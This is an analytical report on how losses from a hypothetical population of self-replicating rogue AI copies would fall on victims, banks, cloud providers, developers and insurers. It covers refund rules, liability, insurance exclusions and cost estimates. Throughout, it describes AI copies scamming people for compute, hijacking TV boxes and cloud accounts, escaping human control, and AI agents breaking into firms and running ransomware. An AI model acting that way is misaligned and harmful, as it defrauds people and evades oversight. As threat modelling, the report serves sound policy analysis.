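The UK has required refunds for APP fraud since 7 October 2024, and Seers, reporting for Reuters in June 2026, described it as the only country that does. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's payments regulator, the victim's bank normally has five business days to refund her, up to a cap of £85,000. It may hold back £100, and it recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money. Of the $5,000 (about £3,700), the victim might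 therefore lose £100 and each bank would pay about £1,800. The victim's bank can refuse if she was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, but not if she was vulnerable in a way that made it hard to protect herself.

The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most transfers between a customer's own accounts. A romance-baiting victim who buys cryptocurrency would therefore usually have no right to a refund under it.

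EU law already protects bank customers strongly when the thief makes the transfer. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerns a customer of a Polish bank who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, she entered her login details, and the thief transferred about €700. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The court ruled that a bank has to refund the customer by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The bank can then try to get the money back from her, but it has to prove that she was grossly negligent.

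A new EU regulation would extend refunds to one kind of authorised payment, in which the fraudster poses as the victim's own bank. The victim would have to report the fraud promptly to both the bank and the police, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). Victims of fake investments would still not be refunded. The Council of the EU adopted the text on 29 October 2026, and the Greek news site Dnews expected the European Parliament's final vote to begin on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *The New EU Payments Rulebook (PSD3/PSR)*, so victims could not claim under it before autumn 2028.

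In the United States, federal law limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic payment to $50 if she reports it within two business days of learning of it, and generally to $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank sending her statement. These limits don't apply to payments she makes herself. A consumer who is tricked into sending $5,000 can therefore lose all of it, while one who is tricked into revealing her password, which a thief then uses to take the same amount, may lose $50 or less if she reports it promptly.

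Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing that leads to unauthorised payments. If the bank fails in a listed duty, such as sending alerts in real time, it pays the whole loss. If the bank does its part but the phone company fails to block scam texts as required, the phone company pays. If neither fails, the framework gives the victim nothing. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, also makes compensation depend on a firm's failure, but it covers authorised payments too. It applies to an industry only after the government designates that industry, and the government planned to start with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms.

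### Did refunds reduce fraud?

Britain has the only good data on mandatory refunds. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money they lost to scams covered by the refund rule, between October 2024 and March 2026. Across all authorised push payment (APP) scams, including those the rule does not cover, Frontier Economics found that banks' refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%. The refunded share varied by bank from 21% to 94%, although differences in how banks record scams explain some of that gap.

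The figures for total losses seem to contradict each other. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that APP losses rose from £460 million in 2023 to £576.4 million in 2025, including a 19% rise in the last year. Losses from all kinds of payment fraud were £1.17 billion in 2024, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, and about £1.3 billion in 2025. But Frontier Economics found that the value of APP scams on Britain's main instant payment system was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

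The figures differ mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the money leaves the account. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule existed. The payment date is therefore the right one for judging the rule. But to compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams reported within six months, so it cannot tell whether investment fraud fell. UK Finance reasonably objects that figures based on the payment date are incomplete.

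The rule probably caused part of the fall. Banks that received stolen money had paid nothing before, and now they pay half. The five firms with the highest rates of scam money received, relative to their total payments, cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. The worst firms had started with rates 25 to 40 times those of the best, a gap too large to be mostly bad luck, so their improvement is unlikely to be mostly the usual recovery after an unusually bad year.

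Some of the fraud may have moved to payments sent abroad, where losses from APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Banks and other payment firms also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Frontier Economics estimates the rule's net benefit at between minus £4 million and plus £8 million a year, assuming that the rule caused the whole rise in scams abroad and that scams that take longer to be reported fell as much as the others. It thinks the true figure is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule.

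If a rogue population ran scams, refunds alone would only move the losses from victims to banks, and then to the banks' shareholders and customers. The total would fall only if the banks responded by stopping scams, which would also cost money. The Payment Systems Regulator plans a formal consultation on changes to the refund rule for December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

### Do refunds make people careless?

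In theory, refunds give customers less reason to guard against losses. Suppose that ten minutes of checking would cut a customer's chance of losing $5,000 from 2% to 1%. Without refunds, the check saves her $50 on average. If her bank would refund all but £100 (about $134), the check saves her only $1.34 on average, and she may not bother.

There is little sign of this in Britain so far. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. Banks rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and only 0.2% because they established that the customer had invented the scam.

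The rejection rates are weak evidence, though. Banks told Frontier Economics that the test for carelessness is hard to apply even when they think a customer should fail it, and a few suspected more invented claims than they could prove. Small purchase scams also increased in spring and summer 2025, and people would probably get careless about small purchases first. Part of that increase may come from fraudsters splitting one theft into several payments.

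A comparison from 2023, before the rule, is more useful. Banks that had signed a voluntary refund code returned 68% of APP losses, and most of the others returned 17%. Average losses on payments covered by the code were about a quarter of those on other payments. The two groups of customers may have differed in other ways, but if refunds had made people very careless, losses should have been higher on the covered payments.

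People also have to know about a refund before it can make them careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the British rule existed. Carelessness could grow as more of them find out, so the first year's results are not conclusive. So far the effect looks small, and smaller than the effect of making banks pay.

### Who gets hurt most

The losses that Americans over 60 reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $7.7 billion, about 37% of the total. That is only a little higher than their share of the adult population, which is roughly three in ten, although some complaints do not give an age. They may lose more because they have more savings, rather than because they are easier to fool. Retired people also have less time to earn the money back.

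If AI made $50 thefts profitable, the losses would spread to younger and poorer people, who now lose too little to add much to the FBI's total. Dollar totals would understate the harm to them, because a $5,000 loss is half the savings of someone with $10,000 but only 0.5% of the savings of someone with $1 million.

Small firms have weaker protection than individuals. The British rule covers businesses only if they have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million, so a builder with 12 employees has no right to a refund. Business and other non-personal accounts lost £76 million to APP scams in 2025. In the United States, the consumer limits do not apply to business accounts, and a bank can often refuse to refund an unauthorised payment if it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure.

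Victims in poorer countries may have no refund rule, no ombudsman and no bank that can afford to pay. Someone who earns $5 a day and loses $50 has lost ten days' pay. It is hard to say how common such losses are, because GovAI assumed in its worldwide estimate that poorer countries lose the same share of their income as Britain and America.

Frontier Economics also lists distress, anxiety, shame and a loss of trust in other people among the harms to victims, but does not estimate their monetary cost. Only half of APP victims ask for their money back, perhaps partly because the others are ashamed or don't know that they can. A refund would also do little to help someone who learns that a friend of several months was a program.

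### The bill for stolen cloud time

Someone whose cloud account is hijacked has much less protection than someone whose bank account is hijacked. The large providers' standard terms generally make customers responsible for whatever happens on their accounts, including what a thief does with a stolen key. Providers often reduce or cancel the resulting charges, usually after the customer has secured the account, but they do so at their own discretion.

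The size of the bill is also a poor measure of what the theft cost. Suppose a thief runs up $10,000 in charges for computing that cost the provider $4,000 to supply. If the customer pays in full, the provider gains $6,000 from the theft. If the provider cancels the bill, it loses $4,000. In both cases the customer and provider together lose $4,000, not counting the cost of sorting it out.

A provider that collects the full bill has little financial reason to stop the theft beyond protecting its reputation and avoiding the risk that the customer won't pay. British banks that received stolen money were in a similar position before October 2024. If providers had to cover half of each bill run up by a thief, they would have more reason to question a sudden jump in spending like the Mexican developers', or to set a spending limit on every new account. Some customers would falsely claim that a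 thief had used their key, so providers would need to investigate claims. Providers might also suspend honest customers whose business had suddenly grown.

### When there is nobody to prosecute

A rogue AI cannot go to prison, and it is not a legal person, so a victim cannot sue it. This matters less than it seems for ordinary scams, because police catch so few romance-baiting scammers that even if everyone they caught got ten years, the average scammer could expect less than two days in prison. Arrests matter more against large operations that depend on a few people, such as the Methbot ad fraud.

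Recovering the money would be harder too. If a copy spent the victim's $5,000 on rented computers, the hosting company could keep it in many legal systems, as long as it accepted the money in good faith for a real service. An exchange could freeze cryptocurrency in a customer's account, but a court order would not help recover coins from a wallet if only the copies had the key.

Some rogue AIs would have a human offender behind them, like the people who launch copies for profit in Ånestrand's story, and prosecutors could charge those people if they could find them. But an offender with $20,000 in savings cannot repay $50 million in losses, and a copy that escaped by accident or descended from many others may have no human offender behind it.

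The remaining candidates are companies that made the harm possible or failed to stop it. One sensible test is which of them could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose a maker of TV boxes could secure each one for $1, and one insecure box in 50 gets hijacked and does $100 of harm to other people. The expected harm is $2 per insecure box, so it is worth spending $1 to prevent it. Buyers have little reason to pay the extra dollar, since most of the harm falls on strangers, but a maker liable for the harm would have good reason to pay it.

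Device makers are good candidates in principle to bear the losses, but some have gone out of business, and a seller of $55 off-brand boxes may have no assets in the victim's country. Making importers and large retailers liable would solve part of this problem, but it would do nothing about the millions of insecure devices already in people's homes.

Developers decide whether to release a model's parameters, and nobody can undo a release. Liability would give them a reason to test whether a model can replicate before releasing it, and the large ones could pay substantial claims. But a victim would have to show which model had cheated her, and other people may have fine-tuned it several times by then. A developer abroad might ignore the judgment. Strict liability could also stop useful releases, such as the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its own break-in. Liability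 seems more reasonable for a developer that skipped tests or ignored bad results than for everyone who publishes a model.

The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, property damage and destroyed data but not purely financial losses, so it will not cover the $5,000 transfer. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

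Cloud providers can shut down a copy of the AI once they find it, and they earn money from hosting it. But they can't easily tell what a customer's program is doing without inspecting private data, and a copy using a customer's stolen key looks like that customer. If providers were liable for everything their machines did, they would probably demand identity documents from every small developer. A duty to act quickly on credible reports would burden honest users less.

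Banks want online platforms to pay more, because most scams start online or by phone. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that refunds are not stopping fraud and calls for tougher duties on the largest platforms. The new EU regulation partly meets this demand. Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would owe money to the banks that had refunded victims. A rogue AI could post a new advertisement before anyone reported the old one, so this rule would work best against scams that stay up for a long time. Making platforms liable for content they did not know about would catch more scams, but would also give them a reason to remove honest posts and refuse new users.

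The evidence is strongest for making banks bear the losses, because the British results suggest that banks prevent more fraud when they have to pay for it. Banks can also refund a victim without anyone finding the offender, so the British rule would work the same way if the offender were an AI. But a bank sees only the payment, not the weeks of conversation that led to it. Refunds would not help people whose computing power was stolen, and they would push a rogue population towards cryptocurrency.

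Another reason to start with banks is that most individual losses would be small. In the nuisance scenario, most victims would lose too little to hire a lawyer, and nobody would sue over a $55 TV box. A rule that pays only after the victim proves a company's failure would leave most of them uncompensated, unless an ombudsman or regulator built the case for them. A bank that had refunded 10,000 customers $50 each would have a claim of $500,000, enough to justify suing a platform.

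## Could the losses be insured?

A victim who can't recover a loss from a bank or a platform may still have an insurer. Insurers could cover a great deal of damage from a rogue population, as long as the damage didn't all happen at once.

### The price of a steady risk

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 2% chance per year of a break-in that costs $100,000. The expected annual loss is $2,000 per firm. If the insurer pays out 60% of its premiums in claims and keeps the rest for expenses and profit, it has to charge each firm about $3,300 a year. If a rogue population doubled the number of break-ins, the premium would rise to about $6,700, but firms could still buy cover.

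This works because the break-ins are independent of each other. The insurer expects 200 claims a year, and in about 95% of years it will receive between 172 and 228. Its $33 million in premiums covers any number in that range. Policies usually last a year, so if claims keep rising, the insurer can raise its price at the next renewal.

Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same software, and that each year there is a 2% chance of an attack that hits them all. The expected loss is still $2,000 per firm, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. It would take 30 years to collect that much in premiums. To be sure it can pay, the insurer needs about $970 million of capital on top of one year's premiums, and investors want a return for putting that money at risk. At 8% a year, that return would be about $77 million, which would raise the premium to about $11,000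 and lead many firms to go without insurance.

A rogue population would mostly cause steady losses, since its copies would need new machines every day. But copies that run the same model may all find the same flaw in the same week. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, argue that AI attacks will produce correlated losses for this reason. Their example is a ransomware attack, reported by Sysdig in July 2026, that an AI agent carried out without human direction. The agent got in through credentials that nobody had changed and a flaw that already had a fix. Many other systems share these weaknesses.

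Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* cites industry modelling in which one malware attack causes insured losses equal to a year of cyber premiums worldwide. Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages PCS Latest Cyber Kitty Cat Events* reports that more than 70,000 organisations were affected when part of Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025. The estimated insured loss was only between $38 million and $581 million, at most about 4% of a year's premiums. But that outage reportedly lasted no more than 12 hours, and firms would need much longer to recover from having their files wiped.

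### Who has cover now

Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects that cyber insurance premiums worldwide will total $16.4 billion in 2026. Most small businesses have no cyber insurance.

| Size of business | Share with cyber insurance | Premiums in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | 5–10% | $4.9 billion, together with the next row |
| Small and medium | 10–20% | |
| Mid-market | 40–50% | $4.1 billion |
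| Large | 60–70% | $7.4 billion |

If cyber insurers everywhere paid out 53% of their premiums, as American ones did in 2025, claims would total about $8.7 billion. That is less than 2% of GovAI's $500 billion estimate of cybercrime losses, and about 4% of the part that falls on businesses. The shares of these losses that insurance covers are lower still, because cyber policies also pay for accidents.

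Swiss Re's breakdown leaves out households, and American regulators stopped collecting data on identity theft cover with the 2024 filings. For individuals, bank refunds partly replace insurance. Insurance is also a poor way to cover small losses, because checking a claim for a $55 TV box could cost more than the box. Policies usually have a retention, an amount the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. With a retention of $5,000, the typical harmed business in the British survey, which lost £560 or less, would receive nothing.

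Swiss Re says cyber insurance prices fell by about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, the fourth yearly fall in a row, because insurers want to sell more cover than businesses want to buy. Meanwhile, the rating agency AM Best reports that American insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims, rose to 53% in 2025, the first time it had exceeded 50% since the ransomware wave of the pandemic (Insurance Journal, *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*, 2026).

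The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, counts nearly 50,000 claims in 2024, almost 40% more than the year before. Insurers closed 28,555 claims without paying and 9,941 with a payment. The unpaid share, about three in four, overstates how often insurers refuse claims, because many of the unpaid claims were on excess policies, which pay only when a loss exceeds the limit of another policy. Excluding excess policies, insurers paid about 35% of the claims they closed, and some of the unpaid ones may have been smaller than the retention.

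Reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers, have an interest in describing a large unmet need. Munich Re collected $1.7 billion in cyber premiums in 2025, as it reports in *The market will double every five years*. Its *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) forecasts that the cyber insurance market will grow from nearly $15 billion in 2025 to about $28 billion in 2030. That would take growth of about 13% a year, while Swiss Re puts growth since 2022 at 5%.

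Prices can't fall indefinitely while claims rise. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* warns that underpricing could end in a sharp correction like the one in 2021. That year, American premiums rose by 61% and the number of policies fell by almost 7%, according to the NAIC. A rogue population that kept raising the number of claims could set off another correction, and some firms would lose their cover just as break-ins became more common.

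Selling more policies to small firms would only partly solve the problem. *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* cites AM Best's warning that wide take-up among these firms could expose insurers to more losses from a single event. Insurers also pass much of the risk to the same few reinsurers. According to NAIC, they passed on 50–65% of cyber premiums in 2022, and five reinsurers write about 62% of that business.

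### Would a policy pay if nobody owned the AI?

Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, has directed its members to exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, a model clause dated January 2023, excludes losses from a cyber operation that is part of a war or that seriously disrupts a country's essential services or defence. Under the clause, an attack is a cyber operation only if it is carried out "by, at the direction of, or under the control of a state". An attack by an AI that nobody controls doesn't meet that definition, so the exclusion would not apply.

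Some rogue AIs might work for states, as a fifth of them do in Ånestrand's story. Under the model clause, the insurer would usually still have to pay for their break-ins, because hijacking one firm's server doesn't disrupt a country. But Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, lists a stricter type of clause that Lloyd's also allows, which excludes every state-backed attack, so a claim could depend entirely on whether the AI was working for a state.

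The insurer has to prove that a state was behind the attack. An earlier version of the model clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, made the government's attribution the main factor and let the insurer rely on a reasonable inference until the government made one. Identifying the AI model would prove little if it was open-weight. The insurer would need evidence of who was directing that particular copy, such as its instructions or the address to which it sent stolen files. If a state had launched the copy and then lost control of it, the clause does not make clear whether the exclusion would apply.

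Insurers can't count on courts to read a war exclusion broadly. The drug company Merck won its case over losses from the NotPetya worm because the court held that the exclusion covered only traditional warfare. *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by the law firm Kennedys, disagrees with the decision but notes that it did not rest on doubts about who was responsible. Under the old wording, clear evidence of a state's involvement would therefore not have been enough for insurers to refuse to pay.

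Turk, then chief underwriting officer at Lloyd's, acknowledged that states are not the only source of attacks that can hit many policyholders at once. An attack by a rogue AI that wiped thousands of machines could fall outside the exclusion for state-backed attacks and still cause the kind of loss Lloyd's is trying to limit. After one such attack, insurers would probably write a new exclusion that didn't mention states.

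Infrastructure exclusions apply regardless of who the attacker is. Beazley's *First Party Cyber* (2021) excludes losses from failures of power, telecommunications or internet services outside the customer's direct control. If hijacked TV boxes flooded an internet provider with traffic and cut off a shop's connection, the shop probably couldn't claim. Policies sometimes cover a failure at an IT supplier, according to Reed Smith's *Navigating common exclusions in cyber policies*.

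Limits on cover for unpatched systems could matter more, because a rogue population would run largely on machines that nobody updates. Chubb's *Widespread Events* (2021) describes a policy that gives customers 45 days to install a fix. After that, the customer's share of any loss rises, and it rises again at 90, 180 and 365 days. Allens' *A ticking time bomb* (2023) reports that many policies also restrict cover for products that their makers no longer support, and that some cut the maximum payment to as little as 5–10%.

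Coalition's *Taking Responsibility in the Age of Non-Stop CVEs* argues against these exclusions, which it says are not widespread. About 60% of Coalition's customers had at least one flaw that could trigger one such exclusion, but criminals were known to have exploited only about 1% of the flaws that exclusion covered. Coalition is an insurer that competes by not using these exclusions. Its argument is reasonable today, but it depends on attackers ignoring most flaws, and cheap AI labour would make more of them worth exploiting.

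### The AI exclusions of 2026

In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO forms are the basis for many American policies, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. This insurance pays when somebody sues the policyholder over an injury or damaged property. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that the broadest exclusion removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusion defines generative AI by what the system can do and doesn't mention who owns it.

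Suppose a rogue AI hijacks the heating controls in a block of flats and the heating fails. A tenant becomes ill and sues the landlord. If the landlord's liability policy excludes injuries arising out of generative AI, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies even though the landlord never used any. The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion for other kinds of liability policy, which applies to the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". That could include a rogue AI that nobody is using or deploying, because somebody developed it.

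It is unclear how many policies contain such exclusions. Artzt and deVadoss write that most large insurers have adopted the Verisk wording or something broader. But one of the people who wrote the exclusions says in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that he doesn't know how many insurers use them. In an interview for Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), Erin Kenneally says she believes exclusions are growing faster than new cover, though her company sells data for pricing AI risks. As of July 2026, there was no leading court case on what the exclusions mean.

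Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading ones now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI. The limits can be low, though, so a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

### How insurers reacted to the rogue agents

After AI agents belonging to OpenAI and other developers broke into outside companies, insurers mostly clarified their policies instead of withdrawing cover. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording in August 2026. QBE's head of cyber called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Experts interviewed for *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026) thought claims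 could become more frequent.

One difficulty is whether an AI acting on its own counts as an attacker. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* describes this as far from clear under existing policy wording. The hardest cases involve a company's own AI agent, which may do damage using access the company gave it. A rogue AI that breaks in from outside is easier to fit into an ordinary policy, because nobody authorised its access.

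Reuters reports that some insurers are discussing policy exclusions for losses that a single AI model causes at many organisations. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 related claims. He was talking about an error by one AI provider, but many copies of one rogue model could cause similar claims.

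### Does insurance reduce the damage?

In the earlier example, each firm pays $3,300 to cover an expected loss of $2,000. Much of the difference goes to running the insurance, so insurance raises the total cost unless it also prevents some losses.

Insurers can prevent losses by rewarding good security. The insurer Coalition reduces the retention for customers who go a year without a claim and take steps such as fixing critical flaws within 30 days of a warning. It sends warnings for only about 0.15% of published flaws, so customers can concentrate on the dangerous ones. Coalition gives no figure for the break-ins it has prevented.

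NAIC reports that the average ransom paid by Aon's American clients fell by 77% in 2024, and credits better security and negotiation. But insurance may not be the reason, because the share of all victims who refused to pay also rose, to 64% in a Verizon study. Insurers have little influence over very small firms, most of which don't buy cover. And if a rogue AI quietly uses a customer's server to attack strangers, the insurer may face no claim and has little reason to demand a fix.

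Insurance that covers ransoms could increase attacks. If restoring a firm's files would cost $200,000 and the ransom is $50,000, paying is cheaper for the insurer, although the money may fund the next attack. Suppose each attack costs the attacker $5,000. If one victim in 20 pays, the attacker collects an average of $2,500 per attack and loses money. If insurance raises the share who pay to one in eight, the average rises to $6,250, which covers the attacker's costs and lets it continue. A rogue population that would otherwise die out could then grow.

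The American figures don't show this happening. In 2024, ransoms fell and claims rose by almost 40% while the number of policies stayed almost the same, but neither change isolates the effect of insurance. Ransom cover wouldn't help with attacks like the one Sysdig reported, because that agent threw away the key needed to recover the files.

### Should governments cover the worst year?

Artzt and deVadoss point to nuclear power as a precedent. No insurer would offer unlimited cover for a reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited operators' liability and put public money behind private insurance.

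A cyber backstop could work similarly. Suppose an attack causing $50 billion in insured losses happens once in 50 years. Insurers would pay the first $16 billion, about one year's premiums, and the government would pay the other $34 billion. A fee of about 4% on every policy would cover the government's share in the long run. A private insurer would have to keep the $34 billion available the whole time, while a government can borrow it after the attack.

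One objection is that insurers and their customers would worry less about all depending on the same software, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses. A government could reduce this problem by making insurers pay part of every loss. Capping the liability of AI developers, as the 1957 law did for reactor operators, would be harder to defend, because it would give developers less reason to test a model before releasing it.

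A backstop could also crowd out private money. Investors have been buying bonds that cover extreme cyber losses since 2023, and in January 2026 an insurance buyer bought $1 billion of cover for such losses for the first time. The case for public money is weaker if this market keeps growing, although $1 billion is small next to an attack that causes $50 billion in losses.

The law would also have to define which attacks qualify. America's terrorism backstop, created in 2002, requires an act by one or more individuals who are trying to coerce the public or influence the government. A rogue AI is not an individual and may attack only to get processing time, so a cyber backstop would work better if it covered attacks based on the size of the loss rather than the attacker. It would still do little about the steady losses in the nuisance scenario, because insurers can already price those and most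 of the small firms that suffer them have no insurance for a government to back.

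## How much would a rogue population add in total?

Nobody has observed a rogue population, so any estimate of its total cost rests on assumptions. The calculations in this section are original to this report except where a source is cited. One method estimates what others would lose, starting from the computing power the population would use. The other adds a percentage to the current cost of cybercrime.

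### What two million TV boxes could do

Anthropic based its estimate for two million household devices on Kimwolf, a real botnet. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet's swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers* reports that Kimwolf split off from another botnet, Aisuru, and grew to about two million devices, mostly unofficial Android TV boxes. Anthropic assumed that every 15 boxes would run one copy of its 26-billion-parameter test model, which gives about 133,000 copies. In its TV-box test, one copy running across 15 boxes wrote 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, the fleet would write about 4.5 billion tokens a day, enough for some 90,000 conversations of 50,000 tokens each.

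If one conversation in 200 ended in a theft of $136, the average loss Heiding and colleagues assumed for phishing, the fleet would steal about $61,000 a day, or $22 million a year. A model this small may well steal less.

The fleet has more copies than the 100,000 in Ånestrand's story for November 2026, but only about as much computing power as 40 H100s. Centrum.cz gives the 40 as a maximum, and there are good reasons to expect less. Tom's Hardware points out that the test boxes shared a local network, so boxes in 15 different homes would be considerably slower. Setting up the model at the slower speed would take 71 to 150 hours, which is 10–21% of the life of a group that lasted 30 days. Each box also held a different part of the model. If every box had a 5% daily chance of being unplugged, a group of 15 would have a less than 50% chance of still having the whole model at the end of a day,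 unless it kept spare copies of each part.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's report, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic's figure for computing power, at least, is modest.

### The rent a population has to earn

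A population that rents its computing power has to earn at least the rent. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites Silicon Data figures showing that the hourly rent for an H100 rose from just under $2 in January 2026 to nearly $3 by August. Another data provider, Ornn Data, reports a smaller rise of 35% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

The price also depends on the contract. The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 an hour on demand since 1 October (Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*). A Chinese provider quoted 14.58 yuan, or roughly $2, an hour for a five-year lease (Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*). Few providers would sign a five-year lease with a customer who can't prove its identity, so a rogue AI would probably pay closer to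 the on-demand price. The table uses $3 an hour, and at Nebius's price every figure in it would be 50% higher.

The table multiplies the rent by three harm ratios and gives each result as a share of GovAI's $500 billion baseline. For now, the ratios cover only direct losses and response costs.

| Computing power | Rent a year | Cost at a ratio of 3 | Cost at a ratio of 10 | Cost at a ratio of 50 |
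|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 H100s | $1.05 million | $3 million (0.0006%) | $11 million (0.002%) | $53 million (0.01%) |
| 10,000 H100s | $263 million | $0.8 billion (0.2%) | $2.6 billion (0.5%) | $13 billion (2.6%) |
| 100,000 H100s | $2.6 billion | $7.9 billion (1.6%) | $26 billion (5%) | $131 billion (26%) |

Among the larger population estimates is Ånestrand's 100,000 copies, which would need 100,000 H100s at one chip each, or 10,000 if ten copies shared a chip. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline* argues that models of about human ability are too big for a rogue population to exceed "a few million instances". Renting one chip for each of three million copies would cost $79 billion a year. That is more than a quarter of what GovAI estimates all cybercriminals take, so a population of that size would be more than a nuisance.

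A ratio of 3 would fit a mixture of fraud and stolen cloud access. A ratio of 50 fits cryptocurrency mining on a victim's cloud account, or small break-ins with expensive repairs, but a large population would struggle to support itself this way. If it gained $20 per break-in, as in the earlier example of a small firm's server, it would need 131 million break-ins a year to cover the rent on 100,000 H100s. There are about 46 million employers worldwide, based on scaling up Britain's 1.43 million by GDP, so each would have to suffer nearly three such break-ins a year. The $131 billion estimate is therefore not realistic, because a population that needed billions of dollars would have to rely more on fraud, which has a lower ratio.

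The rent is also a minimum for the population's income, but the harm the population does could be smaller. A copy that paid its rent through honest freelance work would hurt at most the freelancers it undercut.

The rent also doesn't limit how much the population could steal. If an H100 handled as many conversations as its share of the Kimwolf-sized fleet, and each conversation brought in as much money, 10,000 H100s could bring in $5.6 billion a year, about 21 times their rent. With 100,000 H100s, the population could hold ten long conversations a year with every person on Earth. Long before it reached that size, it would run short of people willing to answer and of accounts to receive the money. Computing power would therefore limit the scams only while the population was small.

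### When the computing power is stolen

A population that runs on hijacked computers, like the Toronto-led prototype worm in Guan, Blanchard and colleagues' *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, pays no rent and could survive without earning any money, so rent can't be used to estimate the harm it does. The cost depends on how many machines it uses, how often it has to replace them, and how much their owners pay.

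If each of the two million TV boxes drew an extra 5 watts and electricity cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, their owners would together pay about $13 million a year. If boxes stayed infected for 90 days, the population would have to infect about eight million a year to maintain its size. If one owner in 20 noticed and replaced the box, at a cost of $100 including the time to set up the new one, that would add $41 million a year. The total of $54 million a year is about 50 times what it would cost to rent the same computing power.

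Better machines give a very different result. If the graphics card in a good gaming PC does a quarter of the work of an H100, 40,000 of these PCs would match 10,000 H100s. If each PC drew an extra 300 watts, the owners would pay about $16 million a year for electricity. If each infection lasted 90 days and half the owners then spent $200 on repairs, that would add another $16 million a year. The $32 million total is about 4% of the lowest estimate in the table for the same computing power. It is so low because the owners weren't using most of the processing time anyway, whereas someone has to pay for every hour used on a stolen cloud account.

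Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers on the forms a population might take, including a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices and a model that "scams people for compute credits". On these figures, the slime mold would cost society little as long as it only kept itself running. But it could still run scams and use the proceeds to rent more chips.

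### Adding a percentage to existing cybercrime

The second method needs no assumption about hardware. If a rogue population added 1%, 5% or 20% to the baseline, the extra cost would be $5 billion, $25 billion or $100 billion a year. Lukosiute and colleagues consider a 20% increase fairly modest, because more efficient versions of existing attacks could plausibly cause it. But their figure covers the effect of AI on all cybercrime, most of which people would still commit, so a rogue population could account for only part of the increase.

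About 55% of the baseline is money that criminals take. If the same share applies to the increases, we can estimate how much more money would be taken and how much computing power it could rent.

| Increase in cybercrime | Added cost | Money taken | H100s it could rent all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | $2.75 billion | about 105,000 |
| 5% | $25 billion | $13.75 billion | about 520,000 |
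| 20% | $100 billion | $55 billion | about 2.1 million |

The 1% row is close to the largest population in the rent table, so the two methods give roughly the same cost for a fraud-based population of a given size. Their totals differ because they assume different population sizes. Present-day takings measure how much criminals can get from their victims, and the criminals spend most of that money on wages, bribes and luxuries, whereas the rent is the minimum an AI would need to keep running.

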